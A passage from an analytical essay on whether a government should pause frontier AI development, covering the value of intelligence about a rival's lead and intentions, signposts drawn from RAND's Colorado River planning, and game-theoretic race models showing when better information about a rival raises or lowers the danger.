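That agreement depends on how the analyst models the rival. If the rival either matches the pause in full or ignores it, with equal probability, the pause still fails in 10% of cases, but learning which kind of rival the government faces is now worth 2.5 instead of 0.6, as much as learning the lead. The government gains more from this information because partial responses are no longer possible.

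Beliefs about the lead can matter even more. If officials were confident that it was between 4 and 14 months, the range of Epoch AI's measured gaps, the pause would have an expected loss of only 1.3. Learning any one of the three facts could not then change their choice. Learning both the lead and intent would be worth 0.8, and learning all three facts would be worth 1.1. Officials who trusted those measurements would have little reason to pay for intelligence before this pause, although they might need it before a longer one.

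Officials may still dispute the costs that break-even probabilities depend on. If a failed pause cost 200, the break-even probability would be 7.5%, and a government that put the chance of failure at 10% should not pause. Someone must also judge whether a 60% chance of a fast takeoff is believable.

### Signposts on the Colorado River

A government can also keep learning after it chooses a policy by monitoring signposts, which are observable signs that the world is moving into or out of conditions under which the policy fails. RAND describes plans that combine near-term investments, signposts to monitor, and further investments that planners defer.

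The Colorado River provides the most detailed example. Groves, Fischbach and colleagues (2013), in *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River*, describe research that supported a study of the river's next 50 years by the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states. The analysts ran the existing management plan through about 24,000 futures, which combined different climates, levels of demand and decisions by future managers. As Lempert (2016), in *Informing Adaptive Management*, explains, the plan's vulnerability depended mainly on the average flow over 50 years and the flow in the driest eight years. The lower part of the basin was at risk if the long-term average fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot.)

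Both conditions concern the flow of the river, so the planners knew what to watch. The analysts simulated a manager who checked the levels of the two largest reservoirs and the river's flow over the previous five years. The manager did this every year and, when these fell below set limits, began the next project on a list that included water conservation and desalination. In a follow-on dissertation, Evan Bloom (2015) tested different limits. Acting on milder warnings prevented more shortages but could cost more.

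Bloom also modelled how a planner's beliefs might change. In one example, a planner in 2012 gives a 50% chance to declining supply, 25% to severe decline and 25% to everything else. The river is heading for severe decline, but its flow stays near the historical average until 2020. By 2040, after almost thirty years of accurate measurements, the planner has ruled out the milder futures but is still not certain which kind of decline is under way. A government watching a rival during a six-month pause would have far less evidence, and the rival might hide what it was doing.

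*Informing Adaptive Strategies for the Colorado Basin* (2016), a conference paper on this work, describes one result as guidance on what information in the next decade might lead planners to adjust their strategy. An intelligence agency would need something similar from a vulnerability map. The work also produced a break-even figure of about a 30% chance of severe decline, at which the projects under consideration would probably not be enough and the basin would need larger changes such as water pricing or new markets.

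Signposts can greatly reduce the number of cases in which a plan fails. In another RAND study, of a water agency in southern California, the existing plan cost too much in nearly 120 of 200 simulated cases. Lempert and colleagues report that the number fell to about 30 when the agency took the same first steps but checked the gap between supply and demand every five years and acted if it grew too large. The comparison did not need a probability for each case, but it assumed that the agency could see the gap and still had time to respond.

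Some boundaries on a vulnerability map have no useful signpost. In a study of pollution in Maryland's Patuxent River, a plan could fail because of heavier rain, more paved land or both. Lempert suggests building permits as a possible warning of more paving, but he notes that there is no effective signpost for part of the map. The same is probably true of an AI race, where a new data centre is much easier to see than a decision to exploit a pause.

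### What a country can see of its rival

An agency that knows which facts matter still has to find out whether it can collect them in time. The judgements in the table are rough because little is public about what intelligence agencies can see.

| Target | Possible sources | Delay | Cost | What would stay unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Trade records, company accounts, informants in smuggling networks | Months | Low to moderate | The number of smuggled chips and what any of them are doing |
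| Power and buildings | Satellite images, planning documents, electricity data | Weeks to months | Low | Whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers |
| Staff | Publications, job advertisements, informants | Months | Low to moderate | What researchers on secret projects are working on |
| Internal models | Tests after release, or human sources and hacking before it | Months if the agency waits for release | Low after release, high before | How good the next model will be |
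| Plans | Human sources, intercepted messages | Unpredictable | High | Whether leaders will follow them |

Buildings are the easiest target for intelligence. Epoch AI already estimates the power of large data centres from satellite images of their cooling equipment, and large sites take long enough to build that outsiders have some warning. But the images mainly show what the rival could do. During a six-month pause, the rival would do most of its work in existing data centres, and an agency would need to know how the rival was using them.

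Staff can reveal a project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. Silence from an AI laboratory is weaker evidence, because companies now have commercial reasons to publish less.

Tests of released models are cheap and repeatable, but they may be too imprecise to monitor a short pause. Suppose takeoff is fast and the lead is four months, so the pause fails if the rival works at more than two-thirds of full speed. After two months, a rival at full speed would have gained 2.0 months and one at two-thirds speed 1.3, a difference of about three weeks. The uncertainty range for the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max included the scores of models released more than ten months apart. A test this imprecise could not detect a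 three-week difference, even if the rival released its newest model immediately.

A fact is also worth less if the government learns it late. Suppose three months of safety work brings half the benefit of six, and the government learns halfway through the pause that takeoff will be fast. If it continues the pause, the expected loss is 25. If it stops, the 12.5% chance that the rival is already ahead adds 12.5 to the expected loss and the lost safety work adds 7.5, for a total of 20. Stopping therefore reduces the expected loss by 5, rather than the 10 possible if the government had known at the start, so the value of learning the length of takeoff falls from 4.0 to 2.0.

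America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, told the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI and others to work together to prioritise, collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. It did not specify which facts about those projects mattered most. A vulnerability map could help fill this gap by linking each request for intelligence to a decision. CAISI's tests of Chinese models already provide public evidence on part of the lead, but they cannot cover what Chinese companies have not yet released.

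### Secrets and intentions

Intelligence analysts have long distinguished secrets from mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody already knows, such as the number of chips in a data centre or the score of an unreleased model, and an agency with enough skill and money might discover it. A mystery is a question that has no definite answer yet. How a rival would respond to a pause may well be a mystery, because its leaders may not have discussed it or may intend to decide when they see the terms.

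Official assessments of a rival's aims do not establish how it would respond to a pause. In March 2025, the US intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. A government with that aim might exploit an American pause, but it might also match one if it feared losing control of AI or thought it could catch up later by other means. Even a stolen contingency plan would be imperfect evidence, because leaders often depart from such plans in a crisis.

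An agency can do better by looking for existing facts that would shape the decision. One, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, is how much harm the rival believes a loss of control would cause. Chinese leaders may already have a view on this, and their private briefings might reveal it. An agency could also find out who would make the decision and whether the country had enough spare chips to speed up quickly. The agency still couldn't be certain what the rival would do, but these facts may be enough to move an official's probability estimate past a break-even point.

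The government can also design the policy so that it learns early what the rival is doing. In the example where the rival either matches the pause in full or ignores it, knowing which in advance would be worth 2.5. If the rival has not yet decided, no agency can find this out beforehand. But suppose the pause lapses after a month unless the rival has joined, and each month of the pause brings a sixth of the safety benefit. If the government can tell by then what the rival is doing, it keeps about 2.1 of the 2.5. The most useful preparation for such a pause might therefore be an inspection agreement that lets each side see within a month whether the other has stopped.

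## When knowing more about a rival raises the danger

Under an inspection agreement, the rival knows what the country can see and can observe the country in return. The calculations of what each fact is worth left out both effects. They treated the rival's effort as an unknown that doesn't change in response to what either side can see.

The online course Game Theory 101 explains that a lone decision-maker can ignore unhelpful information. But a rival that knows what a country has learned may change its own behaviour, and the country cannot undo that by ignoring the information.

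### How information can have negative value

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to pause or race. The table gives invented payoffs, with the country's first and the rival's second.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Country races | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each rival would like to race while the other pauses, but if both race, both lose everything. If neither can see the other's choice, there is one equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. Each races with a probability of 50% and expects a payoff of 2.

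Now suppose the country finds a way to see the rival's choice before making its own. If the rival doesn't know this, it still races half the time. The country does the opposite of what the rival does, so its expected payoff rises to 2.5.

If the rival knows that the country can see its choice, it will race every time, because the country will then have to pause. The country's payoff falls to 1 and the rival's rises to 4. The information is worth 0.5 to the country if the rival doesn't know the country has it and −1 if the rival does, so the country should want it only if the chance of the rival finding out is below one in three.

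Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, describe the danger of knowing more about a rival as a general feature of games in which moving first is an advantage. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show that information can help everyone, only the side that receives it or only the other side, or harm both. Zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, are the exception, but only under certain conditions. A race that could end in disaster for both sides is not zero-sum, so the exception does not apply to it.

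### Knowing how capable the rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

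A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it receives $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. When $\mu$ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. Each team chooses its safety level once, and what it chooses depends on what it knows. With two teams, there are three cases:

- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Reducing safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens half of the time. The gain and the cost balance at $s = \mu/2e$, or at full safety if that is above 1.
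- **Each team knows only its own capability, $x$.** It chooses $s = x/(1+e)$, again up to 1. Weak teams take the largest risks, so a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** If the leader is ahead by $\Delta$, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. This isn't worthwhile if letting the leader win, which is worth $(1-e)s$, is at least as good. The leader can therefore be no safer than $s = \Delta/e$, and a narrow lead makes it reckless.

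The table shows the chance of disaster that follows from these formulas.

| Enmity $e$ | Importance of capability $\mu$ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. In the report's abstract, Armstrong and colleagues go further and claim that danger increases the more teams know about one another. The fourth row is an exception to this claim, as they acknowledge in the text. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know both capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

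The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams, full enmity and $\mu = 2$, the chance of disaster is 60% when teams know nobody's capability, 67% when each knows only its own, and 67% when each knows everyone's.

### When luck matters

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up for two states but added luck. If the states' scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, state 1 wins with probability

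$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}},$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. With $m = 1$, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time. With $m = 20$, it wins 98% of the time.

When states learn each other's capability, the danger can fall or rise. States that find they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins, while states that find they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect outweighs the second when luck plays a large part, which makes public knowledge safer than private knowledge. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9 and $\mu = 1.44$, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when $m$ rises above 6.

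That extra danger does not grow indefinitely as $m$ increases, because the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. With the same settings, their formulas give a disaster risk of 49% for both kinds of knowledge.

The space race illustrates the effect of a narrow gap. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he made it a priority after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The first American satellite followed four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues give only one historical case for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private knowledge, so the cases do little to test the model.

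They suggest that races tend to be less decisive early on, when nobody is sure which research will work. If so, publishing comparisons of American and Chinese models would be safer while the route to superintelligence is unclear than once both countries know what to build and are a few months apart.

### Seeing whether the rival holds back

A country can also learn what its rival is doing, rather than how capable it is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two AI firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction $g$ of full development speed. There is no danger while the most advanced AI stays within the level safety research can handle, but beyond that level a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

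If both firms develop at speed $g$, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they avoid the danger altogether. Each is tempted to go faster because its profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Each firm restrains the other by threatening to race from then on if it catches the other racing.

The threat weakens if a firm's newest models stay hidden until release. If release comes $L$ after development, a firm can race for that long before its rival notices and gain a lead of $(1-g)L$ that the rival cannot close. The firm then weighs the extra profits against the danger of the race that follows.

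Whether pacing can last depends on the lag and on how dangerous racing is. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it develops at full speed, and $\beta$ the rate at which they shrink when its rival does. If the danger is constant above the safe level, at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, there are three possibilities:

- If $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing pays better than pacing even if both firms do it, so pacing fails at any lag.
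- If $\lambda \geq (1-g)\alpha$, racing is so dangerous that pacing can last at any lag.
- Between these limits, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough.

The next table applies their formula to invented values. Full-speed development raises a firm's profits at 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%, safety research advances at half speed, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year.

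| Disaster rate above the safe level, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | None |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 38 months |
| 20% or more | Any |

With these values, a two-month lag would matter only if the disaster rate were barely above 10%, while a one-year lag would matter over a wider range of rates. ChinaTalk estimated that unreleased models extend the American lead by two months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal models. This would make pacing possible in more cases but would not guarantee it, because both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profits, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

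Faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models firms that can stop only permanently and that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. A firm learns that its rival has stopped after a random delay. If the delay is short, a firm may prefer to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

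In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all, and a race would bring disaster after a year on average. If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months on average to reach the other firm, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium, although racing forever is another. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is an endless race. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first is better than racing forever, because a willing rival would soon follow. When trust is this low, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none.

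### Why the answers differ

| Model | When the sides choose | Whether one side can respond to the other's restraint | What they learn | Effect of better information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Once | No | Capability | Usually more danger |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Once | No | Capability | Public knowledge is safer than private unless the race is decisive |
| Fudenberg and Koh, July | At any time, but stopping is final | Yes, after a delay | Whether the rival has stopped | Can hurt before it helps |
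| Fudenberg and Koh, September | Continuously | Yes, after a lag | How fast the rival has been developing | Easier to sustain pacing |

When each side chooses only once, it cannot reward a rival for being careful, and learning the rival's capability only shows it how much it could gain by being careless. When the sides can respond to each other, information about behaviour lets each side restrain itself on the condition that the other does too, as a monitored pause would require.

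Learning about the technology rather than about a rival can have a different effect. In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, greater certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing.

The same evidence can reveal both a rival's capability and its behaviour. A test of the rival's newest model shows how capable the rival is, and comparing the result with the previous test shows how fast the rival is advancing. Before any agreement, a government might conclude from these results that it must hurry, while during a pause they could reassure it that the rival has stopped.

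None of these models covers ordinary spying, in which one side learns something the other does not. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying and voluntary disclosure to later work. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) shows that in some games the better-informed player earns less because it is less certain what its opponent will do, even though it knows the facts.

### A rival that knows where the policy fails

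A government can use a vulnerability map to learn when not to pause, but the map would be just as useful to a rival that wanted the pause to fail. The rival could try to create the conditions for failure, or hide them until the pause had begun.

Suppose the government in the six-month pause example knows its lead and assumes that the rival's effort is random. Under that assumption, as calculated earlier, it should pause when its lead is above 3.75 months, and its expected loss is 6.1. But suppose the rival is the opportunist described earlier, which works at full speed whenever that would put it ahead. Then every pause that begins with a lead between 3.75 and 6 months fails if takeoff is fast, and the government's expected loss is 12.2, twice what it had calculated. If it had expected this response, it would have paused only with a lead above 6 months, and its expected loss would have been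 7.5.

The rival can also distort the measurement of the lead. Suppose the government thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival is holding back a model that would reduce the apparent lead by 2.5 months. When the lead appears to be between 6 and 8.5 months, there is then a 50% chance that it is really below 6. Pausing in that range would have an expected loss of 20, compared with 15 for not pausing, so the government pauses only if the lead appears to be above 8.5 months. Its overall expected loss rises from 7.5 to 9.1, mostly because it gives up pauses that would have been safe.

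If the government knew that the rival was hiding 2.5 months of progress, it could correct for that and lose nothing. The uncertainty causes the harm, so a rival that is hiding nothing and wants a pause has a reason to invite inspectors.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe cases of both exaggeration and concealment. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping that the United States would give up competing. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959, and instead of giving up, the United States sped up its own programme. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

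South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret. The United States was suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel, but South Africa still assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. The secrecy prevented an arms race because South Africa's rivals did not know how far behind they were. Exposing a hidden programme can therefore start an arms race, even if it also warns of one.

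### Putting the rival's choices into the model

As the opportunist shows, an analyst who draws the rival's response at random, rather than modeling it as a choice, underestimates how often it comes when it does the most harm. An analyst can include the rival's choice in a model in two ways.

One is to calculate the rival's best response in each run. The analyst varies what the rival wants, instead of what it does. Let the uncertain inputs $x$ now include the rival's aims, and let $v(p,a,x)$ be the value to the rival of response $a$ to policy $p$. The rival chooses

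$$a^*(p,x) = \arg\max_a v(p,a,x),$$

and the run counts as a failure if the country's outcome, $f(p,a^*,x)$, is below the threshold $\tau$.

The other is to search for the response that is worst for the country, whatever the rival wants. A run then counts as a failure if

$$\min_a f(p,a,x) < \tau.$$

Testing a policy against the rival's most damaging response requires no knowledge of the rival's aims, but it can be too pessimistic. If missile strikes are among the possible responses, nearly every policy fails, even though strikes might ruin the rival too. The analyst would have to limit the search to responses the rival could plausibly choose.

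Running both searches shows where the rival's aims matter. Suppose that in half of the runs the rival is too afraid of losing control of AI to exploit a pause. The worst-response search gives the box $L < 6$, $T < 24$, which contains 20% of runs. The best-response search adds a third condition, that the rival is unafraid, which shrinks the box to 10% of runs. In the 10% of runs that are in the first box but not the second, only the rival's fear prevents failure, so intelligence about that fear would be most useful there.

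Both methods multiply the computation. If the rival can choose among 11 levels of effort, 1,000 runs become 11,000. If it can choose again every month for six months, each run has almost 1.8 million possible sequences. Limiting the rival to three levels reduces that to 729.

A country's best response may also depend on what its rival expects it to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, racing and pacing are both equilibria over a range of risks, so the same inputs can lead to either. An analyst could run the model once for each equilibrium and let PRIM treat the choice between them as a categorical variable. To include deception, the model would also have to base the government's decisions on what it observes and let the rival spend resources to change those observations.

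The race models described here calculate how each side would respond to the other, but none is part of a scenario discovery study. RAND's studies of terrorism insurance and munitions do not appear to have calculated an enemy's best response in each run. Researchers in other fields may have combined scenario discovery with such calculations, for instance to protect infrastructure from attack.

### Testing a proposed collection effort

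Before paying for intelligence on a rival, a government could ask whether the information would still help if the rival knew the government was collecting it, and whether it would help if both sides had it.

Monitoring whether the rival is keeping to a joint pause does well on both. It works better if the rival knows about it, since secret monitoring could catch cheating but not deter it. It also works better if each side can monitor the other, because each can then pause without relying on trust. The exception is cases like the one in *Racing to Ruin*, where trust is very low and detection is only moderately fast.

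A secret source on the rival leaders' plans fails the first question. If the rival found out about the source, it could change its plans or feed the source false ones. The source may still be worth having, but the agency should subtract the expected harm of exposure from its value, as in the example where the chance of discovery had to be below one in three.

It is harder to judge whether a precise estimate of the gap between the two countries would raise the danger. A rival that knew the gap was being estimated might hide its best models or exaggerate its progress. If both sides had the estimate, it could calm them if the gap was wide, but it could lead them to cut corners if the gap was narrow and a small lead could decide the race. CAISI publishes its comparisons of American and Chinese models, so both governments already have part of this information.

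A government can sometimes change an effort to do better on these questions. For example, inspectors could report whether the rival had stopped training new models, but not how capable its existing models were. Each side could then respond quickly to cheating, but neither would learn from the inspections that it was only a few weeks behind.
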